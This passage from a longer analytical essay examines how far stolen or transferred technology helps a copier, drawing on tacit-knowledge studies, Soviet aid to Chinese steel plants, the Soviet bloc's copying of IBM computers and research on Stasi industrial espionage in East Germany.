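Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of *The Diplomat* in 2019 that some skills take a long time to acquire however much a state wants them. He was answering what he said was the most common objection, that a state with enough political will can succeed anyway. His example was Chinese jet engines, which were still exploding in ground tests after decades of work. Gady also suggested that China could avoid the problem with cheap anti-ship missiles, which threaten aircraft carriers that cost thousands of times as much. Gilli accepted that countermeasures are often cheaper, but China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently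 didn't think missiles were enough.

Tellis (2019), a specialist in Asian security at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that China had started by copying other countries' technology but could now compete in developing advanced technology. Events since then have mostly supported his view. China has built the J-20 in large numbers and replaced its Russian engines with Chinese ones. In December 2024, onlookers filmed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft, neither a copy of any known American fighter.

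This progress is consistent with the claim that stolen designs are of little use without skill. China spent decades training engineers, building test facilities and producing one aircraft after another, as Gilli and Gilli said a copier would have to. Andrea Gilli told Gady that some countries might catch up with time and effort, but he also said that changes such as globalisation would not end the American defence industry's advantage any time soon. That forecast looks less plausible than it did. If a determined state can acquire the skill in 25 or 30 years, complexity only delays the copier, and an originator that relies on complexity for protection needs to know how long the delay is.

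The delay may also leave the copier stronger, because a state that has to learn to design, test and repair a stealth fighter in order to copy one ends up with people who can design the next. Complexity therefore pushes the copiers that persist towards doing their own research, while those that wanted a quick copy give up or stay dependent. It is hard to say how much espionage helped China, because its engineers were also learning from foreign partners, Russian aircraft and their own failures.

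## How much is left behind when only the object or the documents are taken?

A skilled copier with a full set of plans may still fail to make the technology work, because the people who drew up the plans knew more than they wrote down. Such knowledge is called tacit, and the chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have it.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words and that perhaps nobody could. Whether it could be put into words matters a lot to a copier. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes how Western physicists tried for years to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire crystals and succeeded only in 1999, about 20 years after the Russians. One difficulty was how to grease a thread used in the experiment.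 According to an editorial in *Nature*, the Western group struggled with various lubricants before realising that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

That would have fit in a sentence, but the Russians presumably didn't realize it mattered, so a thief who stole all their notes still wouldn't have learned it.

### Lasers that would not work

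Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, as it spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the North Americans they had learned from.

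Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built one also failed.

In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what was missing. The circuit diagram showed a wire from a capacitor to the top electrode. The capacitor was big and heavy, so people working from the diagram put it on the bench. That made the wire too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. Laboratories with working lasers had built a metal frame, visible to any visitor, to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

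But a visit was often not enough, because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found the machining impossible, and Collins thinks it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, a British team had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly into shape, and an American team had made one with aluminium banister rail.

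Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing information. A Canadian scientist told Collins that an article always shows that you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A thief could get information that was withheld in these ways, but could not get what the originator didn't know about why the laser worked.

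Collins acknowledges that he chose a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so few people had learned the relevant skills in their training.

### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing nuclear weapons also depends on skills that people pass on in person. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, those skills would die with them. A state that later wanted the bomb would have the physics textbooks but would have to repeat something like the original invention.

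Their evidence, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins with how badly the bomb's inventors underestimated the job. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 18 physicists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be easy.

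MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers. By the late 1980s, the designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they still counted a prediction as pretty good if the real explosion came within 25% of it. They said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and found it couldn't be done. One designer estimated that the country had only about 50 good designers.

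These people had a reason to stress their own judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and argued that they needed tests to maintain that judgement. But MacKenzie reports that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious problem is that most of the whole group had only worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones may need much less judgement.

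The spread of the bomb is better evidence about copying. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. Britain tried to copy the same bomb, with the help of more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie's dates allow a comparison with countries that had less to go on:

| Country | What it had from earlier bomb designers | Start of programme to first test |
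|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 3 years (1942–45) |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description | 4 years (1945–49) |
| Britain | A manual written from memory, and some of the people | 5 years (1947–52) |
| France | No design, as far as is known | 5 years (1955–60) |
| China | Soviet training in nuclear engineering, but little on weapons design | About 9 years (1955–64) |

Both copies took longer than the original. But Britain, which had the design and some of the designers, took as long as France, which apparently had neither. So we can learn little from these times about the value of documents or people. The countries differed in money and urgency, and each had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which may have taken most of the time.

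The amount of work the copiers had to repeat is more informative. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. Officials questioned why he needed as many as 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number. Fuchs's information did let the Soviets pursue fewer approaches at once. The British knew what the finished bomb should be like but often not how to make its parts. They had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000.

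The first test in each of these countries seems to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to recreate. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as evidence against the strongest version of their view. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also say that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The need for tacit knowledge evidently slows a determined state down, but it hasn't stopped one with enough scientists and money.

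### Steel plants with and without teachers

You could measure what the missing skill is worth by giving two groups of factories the same machines and teaching only one group to use them. Something close to this happened by accident in China.

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union agreed to help China build industrial complexes known as the 156 Projects, though there were only 139 in the end. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed the 304 steel plants among them for four decades. Each plant was supposed to duplicate a Soviet one, using modern Soviet machinery and blueprints. Soviet experts were to train the staff, usually for about three years. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as production methods, and supervisors learned planning and quality control.

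Nearly everything arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment on the Soviet side, and translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The plants ran on old Chinese equipment while they waited. In July 1960, as the alliance between the two countries broke down, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then, 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither.

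Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, for example, were all meant to copy the same works in Volgograd. The furnace for Taiyuan burned before the Soviets could ship it. The other two furnaces arrived, and a team of experts trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they got to Tangshan. Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited in the early 1960s. He found good steel and systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan, the workers had the same modern equipment but were copying Soviet products "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

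The pattern was similar across the 304 plants. For the first two years, plants with only the machinery did no better than plants with neither machinery nor training. After seven years, the machinery-only plants were making 12% more steel, but their lead then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. The trained plants were making 7.9% more steel than the machinery-only plants after two years, 19.1% more within 20 years and 48.7% more after 40. Productivity changed in much the same way.

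In terms of the catch-up model, the machinery raised the plants' level of technology once and that gain faded, while the training raised the plants' own rate of improvement, so its gains compounded.

Part of the trained plants' lead came from running the same equipment better. Soviet experts taught a way of sampling molten iron that cut the time to check its chemistry from 50 minutes to two, so workers could find problems before the steel was finished. Trained plants also did more preventive maintenance, and customers rejected less of their steel.

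Better operation alone would probably not have produced a lead that grew for 40 years, because the Soviet equipment was obsolete by the late 1960s. Steelmakers elsewhere were blowing oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and casting steel in a continuous strand instead of in separate moulds. China was largely cut off from foreign suppliers, so its plants had to develop these methods themselves. The trained plants were much more likely to adopt them, and their new casting equipment replaced the Soviet machinery. The machinery-only plants were no more likely to adopt either method than plants that had received nothing.

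The Soviet experts had encouraged the plants they trained to set up research laboratories. Those plants later opened their own technical schools, which helped them keep training people when the Cultural Revolution suspended most advanced education. After China began opening to trade in 1978, the machinery-only plants still relied on others for new machines. Compared with them, the trained plants imported 17.2% less Western machinery to replace their existing equipment and 20.4% more to use alongside it.

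### How far to trust the comparison

These results depend on the delays being unrelated to how promising a plant was. Giorcelli and Li found no significant differences between the three groups in the equipment they were due to receive, their distance from coal, or their workforce and output before the transfer. Their output had also moved in parallel for the previous five years. Chinese officials would have struggled to send the machines and experts to the best plants, because both had been prepared for particular sites. Political connections and later government funding didn't differ much between the groups, and the results held when Manchuria, where Japan had built steelworks before the war, was excluded. In other industries, too, firms with training were 38% more productive in 1985 than those with only machinery.

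This was still not random assignment. The 304 plants belonged to only 20 clusters, so chance did not affect each one independently, though Giorcelli and Li account for this in their margins of error. Managers in a command economy also had reasons to exaggerate their plants' output. Giorcelli and Li reply that the output figures came from internal reports checked by others in the industry, and that the data on new technology came from a separate source. No plant received training without machinery, so we can't tell what effect training alone would have had.

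A plant can outperform other plants without giving its county a lasting advantage. Stephan Heblich and colleagues, whose work Giorcelli and Li discuss, found that counties with one of the 156 Projects had lost their lead over similar counties by 2010. Heblich and colleagues attribute this to overspecialisation and a lack of innovation.

The biggest difference from theft is that the Soviet Union wanted the Chinese to learn. A thief is more like a plant that got machinery but no training, though a thief would rarely get brand-new machines. The plants that got neither may resemble a thief who gets only documents. According to Giorcelli and Li's summary of an earlier version, China finished these plants to the original Soviet plans with its own equipment. Their output stayed mostly flat.

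But Chinese industry had very few trained people. In 1957, less than 35% of its engineering and technical staff had any education beyond technical middle school. A copier with better-trained staff could probably have worked out some of what the Soviet experts taught, so the machinery-only plants may have done worse than such a copier would.

### Technical books in Japan

Japan in the late nineteenth century provides the best evidence that a country can absorb much of an industrial technology from writing. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, asked whether countries needed technical writing in their own language to absorb the technologies of the First Industrial Revolution. In countries and colonies with access to such writing, but not elsewhere, comparative advantage shifted towards the industries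 that could use those technologies.

Japan is a good test because its government quickly put a vast amount of technical knowledge into Japanese. In an earlier version of the study, Juhász and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the Japanese industries that stood to gain from Western knowledge, but only after Japan had as much of that knowledge in writing as Germany had in 1870. Japan's exports shifted from mostly unprocessed goods to manufactures in under fifteen years, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024).

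General modernisation would not obviously have favoured those industries at that time, so the books probably did matter. But Japan also hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad, and its readers often had someone to ask. Juhász and colleagues set out to test whether written knowledge was necessary, which leaves open whether it was enough.

The books also described technologies that were already decades old. By then, engineers in Britain and elsewhere had learned which details mattered and explained them to strangers.

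### German know-how after 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies took German technology as "intellectual reparations". This is closer to theft, since the Germans had little say in it. The American programme that recruited Wernher von Braun and other rocket scientists is the famous part, but *Stealing Nazi Science*, a conference talk, describes it as a small part of a much larger effort by several countries. O'Reagan (2019), in *Taking Nazi technology*, calls that effort the largest technology transfer programme in history. (Some historians say the same of the Soviet projects in China.)

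Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019) describes the haul of German technology as fairly limited, and O'Reagan's chapter on the American programmes has "High Hopes, Narrow Gains" in its title. American and British firms had plenty of engineers who could understand the documents and equipment, so they should have gained a great deal if those were enough. According to Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, O'Reagan particularly stresses the discovery that transferring technology doesn't work without people who have the know-how.

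The gains may also have been narrow because American and British industry, already at or near the frontier in many fields, didn't have much to learn from Germany. Chinese steelworkers in 1955 and Japanese manufacturers in 1880 had far more to learn.

### When are documents enough?

The age of the technology probably explains much of the difference between the Japanese manufacturers' and the laser builders' experiences with written knowledge. As a field matures, people work out what matters and write it down, or build it into equipment that others can buy. MacKenzie calls this "black boxing". For example, a group of women at Los Alamos spent weeks on calculations that any computer can now do. But buyers may still have to learn to use the equipment. Iraq bought much of what it wanted for its nuclear programme in the 1980s, then needed time to learn how to use it, and still had no bomb when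 it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Documents are most likely to be enough when the technology is mature, the author was writing for strangers, and the reader has done similar work. Thieves usually want the newest technology, though, and its developers write their notes for colleagues who can ask them what they meant.

Even a very good document can leave the reader with questions. An article published a few years after the first TEA laser gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American university laboratory decided to build a laser from it, the staff first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right.

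A thief can't easily do that, but can try to recruit someone who has built the thing before. Otherwise the copier has to recover the missing skill by trial and error, as the Soviet bomb designers did. Trial and error is easier when attempts take little time or money and clearly succeed or fail. A team with a faulty laser can move the capacitor and try again the same afternoon, while steelworkers may need years to find out that they have been maintaining their furnaces badly. Software is usually more like the laser and, unlike a blueprint, an AI model might itself contain some of the unwritten skill.

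In a fast-moving field, a stolen design may be out of date by the time the copier has learned the skills behind it, though some of those skills might carry over to the next design.

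## When does a copy tie the copier to the original's design?

A copier that has spent years learning to make a foreign design work may find the design hard to give up. This is most likely when the copier chose the design for what comes with it, such as software or spare parts.

Compatibility lock-in builds up gradually. The copier adopts a foreign design because a lot of software already exists for it. It builds factories to make the design and trains people to use it, and those people write more software, which runs on nothing else. All of this makes it more expensive to change to another design. Meanwhile the originator keeps changing the original, and new software comes to rely on the changes. The copier must then make the same changes or lose the benefit it adopted the design for. (AI developers can become tied to particular chips and software in much the same way.)

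In the catch-up model, compatibility should raise *c*, because the copier can use more of what the originator produces. But it may lower *r*, because the copier's own improvements are worth little if they stop the originator's software from running. The Soviet bloc experienced both effects when it copied a computer.

### Why the Soviet bloc chose IBM's design

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. A customer that outgrew one machine could buy a bigger one without rewriting its programs. The models shared an *architecture*, roughly the instructions a program can give the machine and the format of its data. The circuits that carry out those instructions could differ from model to model. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, reports that IBM had built more than 35,000 of these computers by 1970.

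Soviet users had nothing like it. They wrote most of their own software and maintained their own machines, which they often altered in ways that left two computers of the same model unable to share programs. The Soviet Union had one domestically designed family of compatible computers, the Ural, but Goodman describes it as hard to program and poorly suited to data processing. The best Soviet computer, the BESM-6, was mainly for scientific work.

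In 1966 Soviet planners ordered a new family of computers called Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series", which later became the Unified System. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, its chief designer from 1977 to 1990, recounts how the design was chosen in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. The ministry in charge first turned to the institute that had designed the BESM-6, but the institute showed little interest. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture because it would let the new machines use IBM's software, and nobody proposed an alternative.

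Some engineers wanted to improve IBM's design as they copied it. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, writes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the commission insisted on reproducing it exactly. Even a sensible improvement could have stopped IBM's programs from running, so the design constrained the copiers before they had built anything.

In 1969 Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural, proposed switching to computers made by the British company ICL and the German company Siemens, which were ready to help. His opponents answered that a lot of work had already gone into IBM's design, and that it was more popular and had better software. Dorodnitsyn warned officials that Soviet software was at about the American level of 1960. In December the minister decided to stay with IBM, and Rameev left the project. (The real decision may have come much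 earlier. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, writes that a senior Soviet official had leaked it almost ten years before.)

By 1969, neither side was arguing for a purely Soviet design. The ICL and Siemens machines were based on RCA's Spectra 70, an American design that also used the System/360's architecture. Levin therefore thinks the choice between the two sides' proposals mattered little. He says that Boris Malinovsky, whose history of the period appeared in English as *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), exaggerated its importance. But a licence from ICL or Siemens might have come with teachers. The government never provided the foreign currency to buy one, so the designers had to work from IBM's manuals and whatever IBM machines they could get.

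### A programme three years late

The CIA's then-secret assessment *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) describes the programme as "in serious trouble". The Soviets had planned to start series production in 1970. By August 1973 they were at least three years behind, and only the smaller models had reached limited production or customer testing. They had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but the CIA expected only a few hundred.

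When the programme began, Soviet factories were not yet mass-producing integrated circuits or the multilayer boards that connect them, and their magnetic disks were at an early stage too. The engineers had to develop the computer and its parts at the same time. The CIA thought that secretly acquired IBM machines probably helped them reach a prototype sooner. But having an original to look at did not reduce the work of getting from the laboratory to mass production.

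Copying was also expensive. In 1967 Dorodnitsyn estimated the cost of development at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate. IBM had spent about $5 billion on the original. The official rate makes this a poor comparison, but the estimate is far above the 65% of the original's cost that Mansfield found for American imitators. One of the first models, the ES-1020, had roughly the computing power of the older Soviet Minsk-32 and would cost nearly twice as much. The main computer factory in Minsk kept making the Minsk-32.

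The Soviet Union had also persuaded Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland to put less effort into their own computers and help develop the new ones. They agreed reluctantly. All except East Germany already had licences to make Western-style computers, which were incompatible with the new family.

The CIA predicted that Soviet industry would tend to keep the copied design unchanged while technology elsewhere advanced. IBM was already selling that design's successor, the System/370.

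### How the commitment deepened

The design kept changing because the bloc followed IBM to the System/370. Its chief designers first discussed a second series in 1972, when the first had barely gone into production. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) puts total output in 1971–75 at about 1,700 machines, or 10–15% of the number expected.

Virtual memory, which lets a program use disk storage as if it were main memory, shows most clearly how the commitment worked. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), Soviet or East German engineers could have added virtual memory to their first machines. But their version would have differed from IBM's, so the machines could not have run IBM's operating system, the software that manages a computer's other programs. They instead added it in the second series, in the same way as IBM.

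The software was harder to copy than the planners had expected. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. IBM's lowest-level code was practically useless on Soviet circuits, which ran at different speeds, so the Soviets had to write their own. Young programmers found translating somebody else's work tedious, and they did not deeply understand why IBM had built its systems the way it had.

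The Soviet bloc chose IBM's design in large part for its application programs, which do particular jobs such as airline reservations. But in 1977 the CIA found that many of these programs needed more memory than the Soviet computers had, or suited a different kind of organisation. The bloc had accepted the constraints of compatibility but was getting only some of the benefits.

*The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Goodman and Davis, 1978) describes the programme's machines as backward by Western and Japanese standards but very important to the bloc. Goodman wrote a year later that the programme's engineers had learned to mass-produce reasonably modern computers, and that several thousand were in use.

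By then the bloc's own software gave it another reason to stay with IBM's architecture. Przhijalkovskiy reports that the designers of the third series expected the general-purpose computers in use by 1985 to be worth about $16 billion, and valued the users' application software at another $10–12 billion. An incompatible successor would have put that software at risk, so the designers decided to remain compatible despite the extra cost.

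A fast compatible machine now needed several hundred types of specialised chip, each in small numbers, and Soviet chipmakers did not want to make them because there was no profit in it. They offered to supply one or a few types of programmable microprocessor instead. The designers concluded that computers built from these could not be compatible even with the bloc's own second series. They decided to build half of the third series with existing chips and wait for the specialised ones before building the rest. The specialised chips came too late, and the bloc built hardly any of the second half.

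In 1980 the CIA estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the bloc to be using the equivalent of early-1970s Western models in the late 1980s, which would be a lag of roughly 15 years. Przhijalkovskiy agrees that the bloc was falling further behind in the 1980s, but does not say by how much.

The programme ended as the Soviet economy collapsed. The government approved a fourth series in 1987 but cut its funding, and the engineers finished only one machine of the most powerful basic model, in 1995. The Moscow factory closed its production line that year. Soviet and Bulgarian factories had made 16,919 machines in all. They had made about 6,200 by the end of 1980, though Soviet officials had once expected to have 35,000 by then.

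Afterwards about 1,500 users replaced their machines with cheap second-hand IBM computers, and new Russian companies helped move the old software across. Compatibility had tied these users to IBM's architecture but not to the bloc's factories, and it made switching from the copies to IBM's own machines easier.

### Did copying end a capable tradition?

Critics of the programme think it did. *RYAD*, a post on an online forum, calls the decision "a tremendous blow" to Soviet designers. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history, describes it as giving up on outdoing the West. Soviet designers were capable. Until 1973, the BESM-6's processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production, although the fastest American machines were well ahead.

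But that tradition continued. Soviet factories made the BESM-6 until 1983, and the institute that designed it went on to develop the Elbrus supercomputers. The bloc gave up designing its own general-purpose computers, an area where the Soviet record was much weaker. By Przhijalkovskiy's count, factories had made only 325 computers in the Ural family of compatible machines. The BESM-6's designers had also shown little wish to build a compatible family. According to Levin, the institute's head, S. A. Lebedev, expected large and small computers to solve different kinds of problem, so he saw no advantage in making them compatible.

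Levin defends the decision mainly by arguing that nobody in the Soviet Union would have seriously tried to write system software of comparable scope. He helped make the decision, so he has a reason to defend it, but Dorodnitsyn's warning supports him for the 1960s. The argument is weaker for later years. If duplicating IBM's operating systems took as long as writing them, the same effort might have produced a Soviet one. Programmers in Czechoslovakia and Hungary did later write an operating system that Przhijalkovskiy calls original. But they had learned on IBM's, and a new Soviet system in 1970 would have had none of IBM's application programs.

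Both sides may be giving the design too much weight. Poor components and poor management would have delayed a Soviet design too. Some direct evidence comes from Wrocław, Poland, where engineers built a computer with the same architecture using chips from the American company Texas Instruments. Soviet engineers used a Soviet equivalent that performed about half as well.

| | ES-1022 | ES-1032 | ES-1033 |
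|---|---|---|---|
| Designed in | Minsk | Wrocław | Kazan |
| Main chips | Soviet | American | Soviet |
| Development finished | 1975 | 1974 | 1976 |
| Operations per second | 80,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Cabinets for processor, memory and channels | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Power supply needed (kVA) | 25 | 23 | 40 |

The Polish computer was more than twice as fast as the ES-1022. The ES-1033, two years later, was slightly faster than the Polish machine but needed nearly twice the power. The architecture can't explain these differences, since all three machines shared it. The chips may be only part of the explanation, because the Polish engineers also used larger circuit boards and a newer kind of memory. Soviet designers could not simply do the same, because the military authorities forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent.

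Przhijalkovskiy concludes that components had a decisive influence. As chief designer, he had a reason to blame the chipmakers, but in 1973 the CIA also blamed shortages of good chips, along with outdated production methods and a lack of central direction.

Management made things worse in ways unrelated to IBM. The Ministry of Defence required every machine to withstand violent shocks, which made them heavier and more expensive, though the ministry bought no more than about a fifth of them. Goodman explains that production quotas also gave factory managers little reason to help customers install or repair their computers. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. The Elbrus supercomputers were also late, although they were not part of the programme.

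A Soviet design would therefore probably have been about as late, and would have had less software. Lock-in mattered more from the late 1970s, when it limited what the bloc could do about its problems. By then, a design suited to the chips Soviet industry was willing to make might have served the bloc better, but nobody built one.

The programme compounded only in part. The bloc got much better at manufacturing computers, though Goodman thought the Soviets had little choice but to "wait and see" what the Americans did before deciding their next step. In Bell's terms, they had gained a lot of production capability but less ability to design a successor.

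### Makers of IBM-compatible computers in market economies

Companies elsewhere copied the same architecture with better results. Goodman says that RCA was the first to copy it and that Japanese companies were the most successful. The companies copying it wanted to win IBM's customers, who could switch more easily to a compatible computer because their programs would still run. In the mid-1970s Amdahl, an American company, and Fujitsu and Hitachi of Japan began making computers compatible with the System/370. Przhijalkovskiy says that from 1976 Amdahl and Fujitsu used specialised chips that IBM's computers did not yet have.

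Amdahl and Fujitsu could get ahead of IBM in this way because an architecture doesn't dictate the circuits. A compatible computer has to carry out the same instructions with the same results, but its maker can improve its speed, size, reliability and price. They had the chips to do that, and engineers who knew the original well. Amdahl's founder, Gene Amdahl, had been one of the System/360's chief architects.

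Customers in market economies could also buy from IBM, so a compatible computer had to be better or cheaper. Most Soviet customers had to take what the factory made. Compatible machines in the West could also generally run IBM's software unchanged, while the Soviets spent years adapting it.

These companies still had to follow IBM whenever it changed the architecture. In 1983 Hitachi pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain stolen IBM documents, so even a very capable copier could badly want to know what the originator would do next. Competing with IBM did not guarantee success either, as RCA showed when it left the computer business in 1971.

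The successful companies had better chips, more demanding customers and easier access to IBM's software, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered most. But components and outside contacts made a difference even under central planning. The Polish computer with American chips came from a planned economy, and so did East Germany's ES-1040, a reliable machine that could run an unmodified IBM operating system. The CIA called the ES-1040 the programme's one success story in Eastern Europe. East Germany needed at least 7,000 engineer-years to reach a prototype, and the CIA thought close cooperation with West German manufacturers had probably helped. By the end of 1975, East Germany was making only about 100 a year.

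## Does stealing technology weaken the copier's own research?

A government that can steal a design may see little reason to pay its own engineers to develop one. In the catch-up model, theft would then raise *c*, the rate at which the copier learns from the originator, and lower *r*, the copier's growth from its own research.

The copier's position might hardly change. In the earlier example with the fast frontier, a copier that gave up an *r* of 0.1 but stole enough to raise *c* from 0.2 to 0.3 would go from 44% of the frontier to 46%. But it would stop improving if it could no longer steal.

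Detecting crowding out therefore requires data on the copier's research, its productivity, and what it stole. East Germany is a rare case with all three.

### What the Stasi collected

The Stasi was East Germany's secret police and spy agency. The historian Kristie Macrakis says in *Seduced by Secrets* that almost half of the agents it planted in the West were stealing scientific and technical secrets. The Stasi's foreign intelligence arm logged what they sent in a database, which survived the end of the regime by luck.

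Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to estimate what the espionage was worth. Their 2017 working paper of the same title explains the method at length, with slightly different figures. The database lists 189,725 items, each with its date, its source's code name and some keywords. Glitz and Meyersson matched common keywords to 16 industrial sectors and placed about 150,000 items in at least one sector. About two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, but one who worked at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

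They then compared total factor productivity (TFP) in the same sectors of West and East Germany from 1970 to 1989. East Germany's published statistics were partly propaganda, so they used a later reconstruction based largely on confidential internal documents.

### Did the espionage raise productivity?

Glitz and Meyersson measured the gap in each sector as the logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP. They asked whether the gap narrowed more after the sector had received a lot of stolen information:

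change in gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the last three years ÷ East German output) + η × (West-East difference in patenting) − θ × (current gap) + sector effect + period effect

If espionage works, ρ is negative. The patenting term controls for each country's own research, and the current gap controls for laggards' tendency to catch up anyway. The sector effect removes constant differences between sectors, such as chemicals and textiles, and the period effect removes anything that changed the gap in all sectors at once.

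In the published results, an increase of one standard deviation in information cut the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to the think tank ITIF (2022). The estimate in the 2017 working paper was 6.9 points, where one standard deviation was 1.4 items per million euros of output. In that paper, nearly all of the effect came from faster growth in East Germany, with no detectable effect in West Germany.

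The Stasi chose where to send its spies, which could distort these estimates. Espionage would look less useful than it was if the Stasi targeted sectors where East Germany was about to fall behind, and more useful if it targeted sectors that were about to catch up.

Glitz and Meyersson tried to avoid this problem with two instruments, meaning sources of variation in the stolen information that the Stasi's later plans should not have affected. The first used only informants already active in 1970 and assumed that they kept supplying information to each sector in the same proportions as in that year. In the 2017 version of their paper, this made the estimated effect about a third larger.

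The second instrument used the drop in information reaching a sector when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had lost their jobs, retired or feared arrest. These drops probably had little to do with the Stasi's strategy. This gave an effect about two and a half times the original estimate in 2017. But nobody knows why each informant stopped, and if West German counterintelligence was most active where technology was advancing fastest, this instrument would exaggerate the effect. Neither instrument's result differed from the original by more than chance could explain, so Glitz and Meyersson kept the smaller, original estimate.

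They also ran placebo tests on 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the stolen information. If the number of stolen items merely reflected how fast West German industry was advancing, it should also predict changes in the gaps between West Germany and those countries. In the 2017 version, it did so only for Luxembourg, and only weakly. In 18 tests, one or two such results are likely by chance.

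So the espionage probably raised East German productivity, though how much is less clear. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without it, the ratio of East to West German TFP would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Their June 2017 working paper implied only about 6%, and a later 2017 version gave 9.5% on a slightly different measure, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*. By the June 2017 figures, West German TFP was still nearly three times East Germany's in 1989.

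### Which thefts paid off

Most of the material the Stasi received seems to have had little value. From 1980 the Stasi graded many of the items, and it rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". In the 2017 version, these had by far the largest effect on productivity, while items in the two middle grades, about 90% of the total, had no detectable effect. Oddly, items with low grades also seemed to raise productivity, so the estimates for individual grades are probably rough.

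Stolen information also helped most in sectors that were already close to the West German level, which fits the argument that a copier needs absorptive capacity. In the 2017 version, an extra item had about twelve times as large an effect in the quarter of cases nearest the frontier as in the quarter furthest from it, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The Stasi sent most of its information to electronics, where the gap with West Germany was much wider than average, so each extra item may have had relatively little effect there.

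The gain from each batch of information also seems to have faded. In the 2017 version, when a sector's gap was narrower than usual, the gap returned about 59% of the way to its usual size over the next three years. At that rate, a gain of 6.9 points would shrink to 2.8 points after three more years and 1.2 after six, unless more information arrived. Some of this fading may not be real, because errors in measuring TFP produce the same pattern. But the catch-up model does predict that a real gain will fade like this if the copier's own research has not improved.

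### Fewer patent applications

There are no consistent figures for East German research spending by sector, so Glitz and Meyersson used patent applications as a proxy. They compared the information a sector received over three years with its patent applications over the next three, both per million euros of output. They allowed for earlier patenting and for the level of productivity in both countries.

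In the 2017 version, each extra item of stolen information went with 0.115 fewer East German applications, or roughly one application fewer for every nine items. One standard deviation more information would mean 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, about half of the average of 0.31. (A change that large was unusual within a single sector, since much of the variation was between sectors.)

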